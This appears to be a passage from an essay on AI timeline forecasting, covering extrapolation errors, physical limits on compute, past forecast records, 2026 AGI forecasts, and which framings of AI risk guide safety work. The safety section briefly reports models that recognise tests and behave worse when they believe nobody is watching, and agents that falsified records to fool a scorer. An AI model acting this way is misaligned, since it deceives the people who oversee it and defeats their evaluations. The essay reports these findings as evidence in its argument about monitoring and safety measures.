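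They were not a reliable guide to the method either. People first flew in 1783, in a hot-air balloon, so a safety researcher who had spent the previous 30 years studying wings would have prepared for the wrong aircraft. By 1850, the English engineer George Cayley had already proposed an aeroplane with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, so early safety work was much more likely than in 1750 to apply to the aircraft people eventually built. People may not know which of these situations they are in until they understand the technology fairly well.

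The history of flight is also an awkward example for people who want to start early, because engineers learned much of what they know about air safety from crashes. An early aeroplane crash killed a few people at most, and others could examine the wreckage and build a better plane. Hanson expects people to deal with most problems this way. MIRI's comparison is a good reason not to be confident that AGI is centuries away, but it can't show that people need to solve the safety problem before AGI arrives. To show that, supporters of the long-horizon argument need separate evidence that a serious AGI failure, unlike a plane crash, might leave people unable to try again.

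## What today's trends can say about computing in a century

Hawking told Reddit users not to trust anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive, but he based his own estimate of a hundred years on a trend. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, an essay from his last years, he wrote that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they will probably become more intelligent than people in the next century.

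A century has room for about 67 of those doublings, which would multiply computing power by a hundred billion billion:

2^(100/1.5) ≈ 10^20

Small changes to the doubling time make a large difference to the forecast. If it is two years, the multiple falls to about 10^15. If it is two and a half years, one year longer than Hawking's figure, the multiple is about 10^12, a hundred million times smaller than his. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Intel's chief executive as saying that the company's doubling time in 2015 was roughly two and a half years.

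Hawking's pace also can't last a century in a machine of fixed size. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory stores about 1.4 × 10^11 bits. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* puts the densest storage in ordinary matter at around one bit per atom, and a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A one-kilogram laptop whose memory doubled every eighteen months would reach that density after about 73 years. By year 100 it would have to hold 1.6 × 10^31 bits, roughly the most that any one-kilogram, one-litre computer could hold under known physics, and its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

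For a single machine, then, the extrapolation is better evidence that the trend will end than it is evidence of what computers will be like in a century. People could still get more computing by building more machines, if they could power them.

Hawking's conclusion also requires an improvement of much less than 10^20, only enough to overtake a brain. He thought this possible for a separate reason, which was that no physical law stops particles from performing more advanced computations than they do in human heads.

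### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well this kind of extrapolation works. They collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Starting from various past dates, they extrapolated the trend of the previous few years and compared the result with what happened next, more than 6,000 times in all.

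Their model is a random walk with drift. Imagine a man who walks north across a moor at a steady pace, while the wind pushes him a random distance forwards or backwards every hour. The pushes don't cancel out exactly, so the longer he walks, the less sure we are of his position. We also have to estimate his pace from the hours we have watched him, and any mistake in that estimate matters more with every hour that follows. In symbols:

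variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

This is the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost. K is the yearly volatility, or the size of a typical push, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of years of data used. The τ in the brackets comes from the pushes, and the τ²/m comes from the error in estimating the pace.

Suppose K is 0.2 and we have 50 years of data. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 2) = 0.48. Its square root is 0.69, and e^0.69 is 2, so one standard deviation is a factor of 2. The real cost could easily be half the forecast or double it. A hundred years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (100 + 200) = 12, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 32. Two-thirds of that variance comes from not knowing the true pace.

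A volatility of 0.2 is a little low for computing. Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the usual kind of working memory. They also found that the pushes tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress makes another one more likely. Without this persistence, the formula predicts errors clearly smaller than the ones they observed, so the table also gives results with the amount of persistence they needed to match those errors.

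| Yearly volatility | Typical error at 10 years | At 10 years, if pushes persist | At 100 years | At 100 years, if pushes persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (round figure) | × 2 | × 2.5 | × 32 | × 116 |
| 0.24 (transistors) | × 2.3 | × 3.1 | × 64 | × 300 |
| 0.32 (hard disks) | × 3 | × 4.4 | × 255 | × 2,000 |
| 0.38 (DRAM) | × 3.7 | × 5.9 | × 720 | × 8,300 |

These factors apply in both directions, and about a third of outcomes would fall outside them even if the model were exactly right.

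The errors are oddly small, though, compared with a forecast of 10^20. A factor of 32 is only five doublings, which take seven and a half years at Hawking's pace, and even the largest factor in the table is only 13 doublings. If the formula held for a century, someone today could predict to within a decade or two when computers would reach almost any level of power. That is hard to believe, and it follows from the formula's assumption that the underlying pace never changes.

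Farmer and Lafond's data include technologies whose trends broke, and the method still worked reasonably well. But they tested it only up to 20 years ahead, and towards the end of that range actual progress tended to be slightly slower than the forecast. They also mention studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less. The ten-year figures that include persistence are therefore fairly well supported, though they assume more years of data than most of the technologies had. The hundred-year columns only show how large the errors would be if nothing important changed.

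Forecasts that allow the rate of growth to change have wide ranges much sooner. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, used 120 mature technologies to develop a method for forecasting S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Their 90% range for the world's solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, even though the forecast looks only 24 years ahead and engineers understand solar power very well.

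This is still no reason to prefer experts' hunches. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Extrapolations at least come with a tested estimate of how wrong they may be.

### Where physics would stop the growth

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than Moore's law, because companies buy more chips as well as better ones. Suppose that the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and that this number grows fivefold every year. These are rough estimates for the mid-2020s, since companies seldom publish the figures, but the answer doesn't depend much on them.

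In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The sunlight that reaches Earth in a year carries about 5.5 × 10^24 joules, which would be enough for 1.9 × 10^45 erasures. If each operation erases one bit, the largest training run would need more than that after

log(1.9 × 10^45 ÷ 5 × 10^26) ÷ log 5 ≈ 27 years

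If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the date changes by less than a year and a half. If growth is threefold a year instead of fivefold, the limit is 39 years away. Cooling the computers to 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, would cut the heat per erasure a hundredfold but delay the limit by only about three years, even if the refrigerators used no power. Assuming one erasure per operation is generous, because an ordinary chip erases many bits to multiply two numbers. If it erases a thousand, the limit comes four years sooner.

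Real chips also use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s could perform about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation used more than 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If chips didn't improve, a training run whose computation grew fivefold a year would, after about 15 years, need as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth.

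Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, which applies to erasing information, because a computer does not have to erase anything to calculate. For example, an ordinary circuit might output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the circuit has lost the information about which. A reversible circuit passes its inputs along with the answer, so the calculation can run backwards. The computer works out the result, copies it elsewhere and then retraces its steps, which returns its working memory to a blank state without erasing it.

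In theory, a reversible computer could use arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough. It would also need extra memory and have to erase some bits whenever it corrected random errors. So far, engineers have built reversible circuits only on a small scale.

Even a perfect reversible computer would have a speed limit, because a physical system with a given amount of energy can change state only so many times a second. Sandberg cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. If people could turn the Earth's whole mass into such a computer, fivefold yearly growth would reach its limit in about 81 years.

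| Limit on a year-long training run | If it grows fivefold a year | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth, with chips of the early 2020s | 15 years | 51 years |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, at Landauer's limit | 27 years | 93 years |
| The Sun's entire output, at Landauer's limit | 40 years | 139 years |
| The Earth's mass as a perfect reversible computer | 81 years | 281 years |

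The growth in AI training therefore cannot last a century with any technology consistent with known physics. Hawking's slower doubling could last that long in principle, but just before his hundred years ended, a training run that kept pace with it would reach the most computing that all of Earth's sunlight could power under Landauer's limit.

Electricity is a much nearer limit. Suppose the largest cluster of AI chips draws 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its power use doubles every year. After 12 years it would draw 4,096 gigawatts, more than the 3,500 gigawatts the world now generates on average (about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year). Doubling the world's generation in the meantime would delay that point by one year. Since people also want electricity for other things, the doubling will have to slow down well before then.

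### Why growth usually slows sooner

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, emphasised how much computers could still improve. He estimated in 2018 that they switched about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter would allow. He also fitted S-curves to past data on how many operations per second a dollar could buy. The median curve levelled off after a further improvement of about 10^20 times, the same multiple as Hawking's, and he put the chance of at least a 100,000-fold improvement at 95%.

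The fitted curves are weak evidence about where the ceiling is, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it gets close to its ceiling. On the standard S-curve, a technology that has reached 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below the level that pure exponential growth would have produced. The cost of transistors typically fluctuates by more than 20% a year, which would hide a gap that small. Past data alone can hardly distinguish a ceiling 100 times above the present from one 10^20 times above it.

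Trends also stop for reasons unrelated to fundamental physics. Aircraft got faster for half a century, but today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Supersonic airliners burned too much fuel and made too much noise, and most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket. Today's chips are very far from the physical limits, but progress may stop well before reaching them if nobody will pay for further improvements.

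How long computing keeps getting cheaper may depend on how fast production grows. Under Moore's law, cost falls with time, while under Wright's law it falls with the total number of units ever made. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared such rules and found that these two predicted costs almost equally well, because production has tended to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

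Whether the cost of a chip falls with total production or with time could make a very large difference over a century. Suppose the cost falls by a fifth each time the total number ever made doubles, factories have made a trillion so far, and output stays at a trillion every ten years. The total will double in the next 10 years, but the next doubling will take 20 years and the one after that 40. After a century the total will be 11 trillion, and the cost will have fallen by only a little more than half. Under Moore's law, the cost would have kept falling exponentially regardless of output.

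Ray Kurzweil argues that progress as a whole stays exponential even though each technology levels off. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his "cascade of S-curves", in which a steeper curve takes over when a technology reaches its plateau. Computing has worked like this before, when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the long-run acceleration that Farmer and Lafond mention fits his picture better than a fixed rate does.

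But the cascade continues only if someone finds the next technology in time, and aircraft speeds show that this does not always happen. The limits in the table would also apply to every technology in the cascade. Kurzweil's argument is a good reply to the claim that the end of silicon chips would mean the end of progress, but it cannot justify extending an exponential indefinitely.

Faster chips may also achieve less than one would expect from the raw numbers. If a twentieth of a job has to run one step at a time, adding processors can never make the whole job more than 20 times faster. But a better method can bring as large a gain as decades of hardware improvement. Sandberg mentions the fast Fourier transform, a way of breaking signals into their frequencies. The obvious method takes about N² steps for N measurements, while the fast one takes about N log N. For a million measurements, that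 reduces a trillion steps to about 20 million, a gain of 50,000 times. At Hawking's pace, hardware would need 23 years to improve that much. Sandberg thinks such advances are hard to forecast because predicting an insight is often as difficult as having it.

### The record of long forecasts

One extrapolation of more than a century has already run its course. Fisher and Severini tell how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that the amount of coal people extracted kept doubling, and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later extended it to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had doubled every ten years since 1904, it would have grown about 4,000-fold by 2025. It grew roughly tenfold. (AI did improve quickly in 2025, but that hardly vindicates a forecast based on coal.)

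Adams was predicting several things at once. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, include a machine's invention, timing, performance and spread in their definition of technology forecasting. For computing, it helps to separate how much capacity people will have, what method will turn that capacity into intelligence, and when that will happen, because a forecaster can easily be right about one and wrong about the others.

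In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits to imitate a person in typed conversation. He expected that after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was the machine.

Turing's figure for memory capacity was excellent. An ordinary home computer in 2000 with 128 megabytes of memory stored just over 10^9 bits. But no program could do what he described until the middle of the 2020s, when language models began to manage it, about a quarter of a century late. These models tend to store a trillion bits or more, so he greatly underestimated how much memory the task would take. He did fairly well on method, since one of his suggestions was to build a machine that could learn like a child and then teach it.

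Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts, listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Albright asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

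The four best-graded forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst four included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They seem to have been badly overconfident, although Muehlhauser acknowledges that their wording is ambiguous and that many of the forecasts were too vague to grade easily.

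The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more change than came, except in electronics, where they would have expected too little. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs lead to further innovation.

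Extrapolating from established trends is sensible, but it is easier to tell which trends will last with hindsight. Moore's law is famous because it lasted. A forecaster in 1966 would have seen a much longer trend in aircraft speeds than in transistors, and would have needed some other reason to expect the transistor trend to continue.

Older forecasts did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions he examined had come true or were coming true. Experts in a field did no better than other people. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same weakness in Kokotajlo's forecast.

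Wise's results are also awkward for sceptics, because predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions that they would change. Someone who dismisses a forecast of powerful AI because most forecasts fail still has to defend their own forecast that little will change.

### Guessing the date of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the best-known collection of forecasts about AI itself. Brooks cited this study of 95 predictions when he wrote that nobody knows and everyone just guesses. The predictions contradicted one another considerably, and the most common was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

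MIRI quotes Bostrom's remark that since the 1940s the expected arrival date of human-level AI has receded by a year every year. He suspected that two decades suits forecasters because it is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for several breakthroughs to seem possible. It may also be about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers, so they will not be embarrassed if they are wrong.

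Brooks also relied on the study's finding that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a later analysis of a corrected version of the data, in which people who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This may be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. People who made public statements also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, so a collection of public statements probably makes the whole field look more optimistic than it was. In a survey from the 1970s, for example, most computer scientists correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

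The corrected data also count against Bostrom's suggestion that forecasters chose dates that fell after they retired. If they had, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (-0.017).

Some of the 95 predictions can't be judged yet. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2012, for example, was predicting 2032. But the method does not seem to have improved much. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that predictions from before and after 2000 look fairly alike, and treats this as a reason to doubt the more recent ones if the earlier methods were unsuccessful.

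Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In a talk about the study, Armstrong contrasted the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to get most of the way to AGI in a few months, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit. Armstrong advised widening the error bars.

### What still holds over a century

The forum post that quoted Intel's chief executive argues that AI will soon run into limits on computing, algorithms, data, scientific experiments and the predictability of the world. It concludes that AI will probably become no more capable than an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything people have ever learned.

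No exponential lasts forever, and the calculations about sunlight and electricity support this. But growth need not level off near human ability. One commenter on the post also expects an S-curve but thinks its top will be far above human level, pointing out that data centres are free of the limit the birth canal places on the size of a human head.

Most of the post's other points are about speed. Experiments take time, and nobody can simulate the whole world to avoid them. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that AI might leap ahead overnight, but it matters much less over a hundred years, when people or machines could run many slow experiments.

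The brain also proves, independently of any trend, that intelligence can run on very little power. The post's author puts the brain's power at 12 watts. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt power supply could run 83 million brains, and the world's electricity could run about 290 billion, or 35 for every person alive. Nobody knows how to build a machine that efficient. But if engineers can get anywhere near the brain's efficiency, there is room for far more intelligence than people have now, even within the limits that must soon end the present growth in power.

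We can know that something is possible without knowing when it will be achieved, as people did with flight from watching birds. Over a century, even slow progress has time to accumulate. The table shows how long computing power would take to grow by various amounts.

| Doubling time | A thousandfold | A millionfold | A trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15 years | 30 years | 60 years |
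| 3 years | 30 years | 60 years | 120 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 100 years | 199 years |
| 10 years | 100 years | 199 years | 399 years |

If human-level AI needs a million times as much computing power as people have now, they could reach that level within a century even if doubling slowed to once every five years. A trillionfold increase would take more than a century even with a doubling every three years. Nobody knows which figure is right, and as Brooks has long argued, the missing piece may be a method rather than computing power. Hawking's hundred years is therefore only a guess, though a reasonable one even if Moore's law ends.

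Current trends are a poor guide to how much computing people will have in a century, how they will use it or when a particular machine will arrive. But it is mostly wrong to call them a poor guide over ten years. With persistence included, Farmer and Lafond's formula puts the typical ten-year error for transistors, hard disks and DRAM at a factor of about three to six, while their costs were falling by a factor of 90 to 330 a decade. Distrusting trends also does not support Brooks's estimate that AGI is centuries away.

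## What each framing changes in practice

Hawking's horizon of a century now looks long. The best-known forecasts published in 2026 put human-level AI within about 25 years, and several put it before 2030. But the forecasters don't all define human-level AI the same way, and some attach conditions that headlines rarely include.

### The forecasts of 2026

The most distant of these dates comes from a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveys regularly. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median date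 of 2047.

To meet the panel's high standard, a system on sale to the public would have to beat nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A system that outdid nearly every lawyer and accountant but translated novels badly would not qualify.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, forecast a narrower milestone that they call the automated coder. It arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

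Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

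| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks | Possibly in one to two years, very probably within a few |
| Kokotajlo, April | An automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | An automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Expert panel, April–May | AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
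| Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |

Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 could both be right, because a company could have an automated coder that was no use to a hospital. The forecasters disagree more about how fast AI would improve after the automated coder. Brendan Halstead, who also forecasts for the AI Futures Project, thinks AI would probably take less than five years from that point to match top experts at virtually all cognitive work, partly because it would also speed up research on chips. The panel's dates allow for a gap of decades.

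Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Headlines also tend to give only the early end of a range. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Someone who saw a 5% chance of it arriving that soon could agree with that.

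Forecast dates have mostly moved closer since the spring. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly in August, and in November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (2026). (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster.) Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

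In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecast dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. In November the group published a proposal for pacing the most advanced work. If governments adopted that proposal, AI could arrive later than forecast, and the delay alone wouldn't show that the group had misjudged the technology.

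### Whose forecasts to believe

Every group of experts that the careers charity 80,000 Hours looked at had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. The charity's *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

Recent predictions of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen.

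The expert panel had a similar experience. In the spring, it forecast the longest software task an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

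These results are a reason to take the nearer dates more seriously, but they do not show that 2050 is wrong. People can underestimate progress on coding tasks and still be right that AI will take decades to master every profession. If Todd's rule also held over longer periods, Amodei's one to two years would become one to six years. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's date for powerful AI is unlikely to be right.

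### What a near date changes

A trend is more useful when it has less far to run. In August Kokotajlo gave three estimates for a simple model of coding "uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. He put uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. He also thought that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubled every five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

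5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's figures | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
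| Present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range METR measured | 33 | Spring 2029 |

Even large disagreements about the inputs move the date by only about two years, whereas similar disagreements would make a century-long forecast nearly useless. The table still assumes that the gain keeps growing exponentially and that an uplift of 20 is the right threshold.

This reasoning can be circular if forecasters expect a near date because the trend continues, then trust the trend because the date is near. To avoid this, they need to check their predictions along the way. The AI Futures Project does this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. The group estimated that, by August 2026, real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was less accurate on politics, since the Chinese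 government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

The group also extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can complete and from AI companies' revenue. Both methods gave dates close to the one from uplift, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But all three measures rose during the same burst of progress, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow them all. The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have unconsciously favoured figures that fitted their existing views.

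A near date also makes experiments on today's language models more useful, since they are more likely to apply to whatever arrives.

### What the spread keeps alive

The expert panel's figures depend on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is only 80% likely. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That leaves 20% for the rest of the century and 20% for later or never. (The sum is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

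On these figures, a project that needs until 2039 to produce results, which could be a new university department or an international inspection body, has about an 80% chance of being ready in time. A project that takes until 2065 would probably be too late. The long-horizon argument therefore still supports slow work, though a century is now closer to the end of the range than to the middle.

Some forecasters who expect advanced AI soon still think it could take much longer. With Halstead's inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A government that took his view would want emergency plans for the next few years, but would be unwise to abolish its research programmes on the assumption that the outcome will be settled by 2035.

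### What each motive tells people to work on

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to order its medicines. A doctor who worries that the system might want to hurt patients would examine its character. Another, who worries that it will buy whatever is cheapest because its objective is only to minimize cost, would rewrite the objective. A third, who worries that a thief will use it to order opioids, would restrict who can log in.

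**Hostile dispositions.** People who fear that an AI will have a bad character should work on training data and the persona that training brings out. Amodei describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains values and the reasons for them and gives the model an example of a good AI to imitate. He thinks this will generalise better than a long list of rules, since nobody can anticipate every situation. Bad data can be hard to spot, as the experiments with false but harmless claims showed, so developers also need to check what character the model has developed.

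Ordinary tests may not show how a model would behave when it isn't being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's evaluations as tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its inner workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. Amodei therefore wants better ways of looking inside models, which might show how they would act in situations that nobody can safely stage.

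**Wrong goals pursued well.** A pleasant character will not help much if the hospital's system mistakenly treats low cost as the hospital's only goal. This framing calls for writing better objectives, building systems that ask when they are unsure (as Russell proposes), and making sure people can change an objective after the system has started. The last matters most if instrumental convergence is right.

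This work overlaps with work on character. A constitution describes a personality, but developers also use it to tell the model what they want. If it succeeded completely, it would deal with both dangers. Amodei hoped that during 2026 Anthropic could train Claude almost never to go against the spirit of its constitution, a goal he called difficult but realistic.

If the danger is malicious people, the work is on access and enforcement. Amodei argues that society is partly protected because people who are able to cause mass harm seldom want to. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a great deal to lose. Exceptions such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, are rare. An AI that could guide anyone through releasing a plague would remove this protection, so it would add more danger than if ability and motive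 were unrelated.

Amodei thinks keeping such information from determined users requires several layers of defence beyond a model's ordinary training. Governments can also punish people who misuse AI, but punishment does not correct a badly written objective.

Reducing one danger can make another worse. An AI system that obeys every instruction is easy to correct, but it will also obey anyone who steals it. Amodei compares a nation of such systems to "a country of mercenaries". A system with firm values of its own may refuse to obey a thief, but if those values are slightly wrong, it may also refuse to let engineers fix them.

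### Measures that serve all three

The hospital could cap the size of any order, require a pharmacist to approve unusual ones, keep a record that the system cannot edit, and make sure staff can switch the system off. These precautions would help against a hostile system, a badly directed one, and a thief, and the hospital could take them before knowing which to expect.

AI companies can monitor how their models behave in use, limit what a model can do without approval, and tell other companies when something goes wrong. Amodei wants laws that require openness from every frontier company, because the most careless one can endanger everyone. He supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require transparency from the largest developers, and he would add stricter rules if evidence showed they were needed.

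Publishing a problem does not fix it, and monitoring is less effective against a system that knows it is being monitored and has a reason to hide its behavior. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified records to fool a scorer. Still, monitoring can catch many failures early, and it produces evidence about which of the three dangers is most serious.

Some people hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this, because systems built by similar methods may fail in the same way. Even a few bad systems could do great damage if attacking is easier than defending.

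### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, each with a short introduction. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what each group read would differ in subject but not in tone.

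The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to roughly one reader in four raising their answer by a point. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

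The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after the correction. In the third study, which had more people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In every group in that study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

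The experiments are good evidence that readers who start to worry about extinction don't stop worrying about fraud or bias. But people can rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas a ministry with one budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and official attention.

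### Which warnings move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times on average.

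Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Because people had to choose between messages, the results show only that existential risk was less compelling than the other themes, not that it had no effect. They are therefore compatible with what Hoes and Gilardi found. Participants also did not have to sign or write anything.

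Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could change the theme's average a lot. One of the mental health messages read: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, that theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. This suggests that wording can matter a good deal, although Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more.

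They blame the poor result for existential risk partly on how far off it is. They also suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, and they worry that films have made an AI takeover look like a superhero villain's plot. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. A message about losing one's job differs from one about extinction in subject, severity and familiarity as well as timing.

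### The comparison still to make

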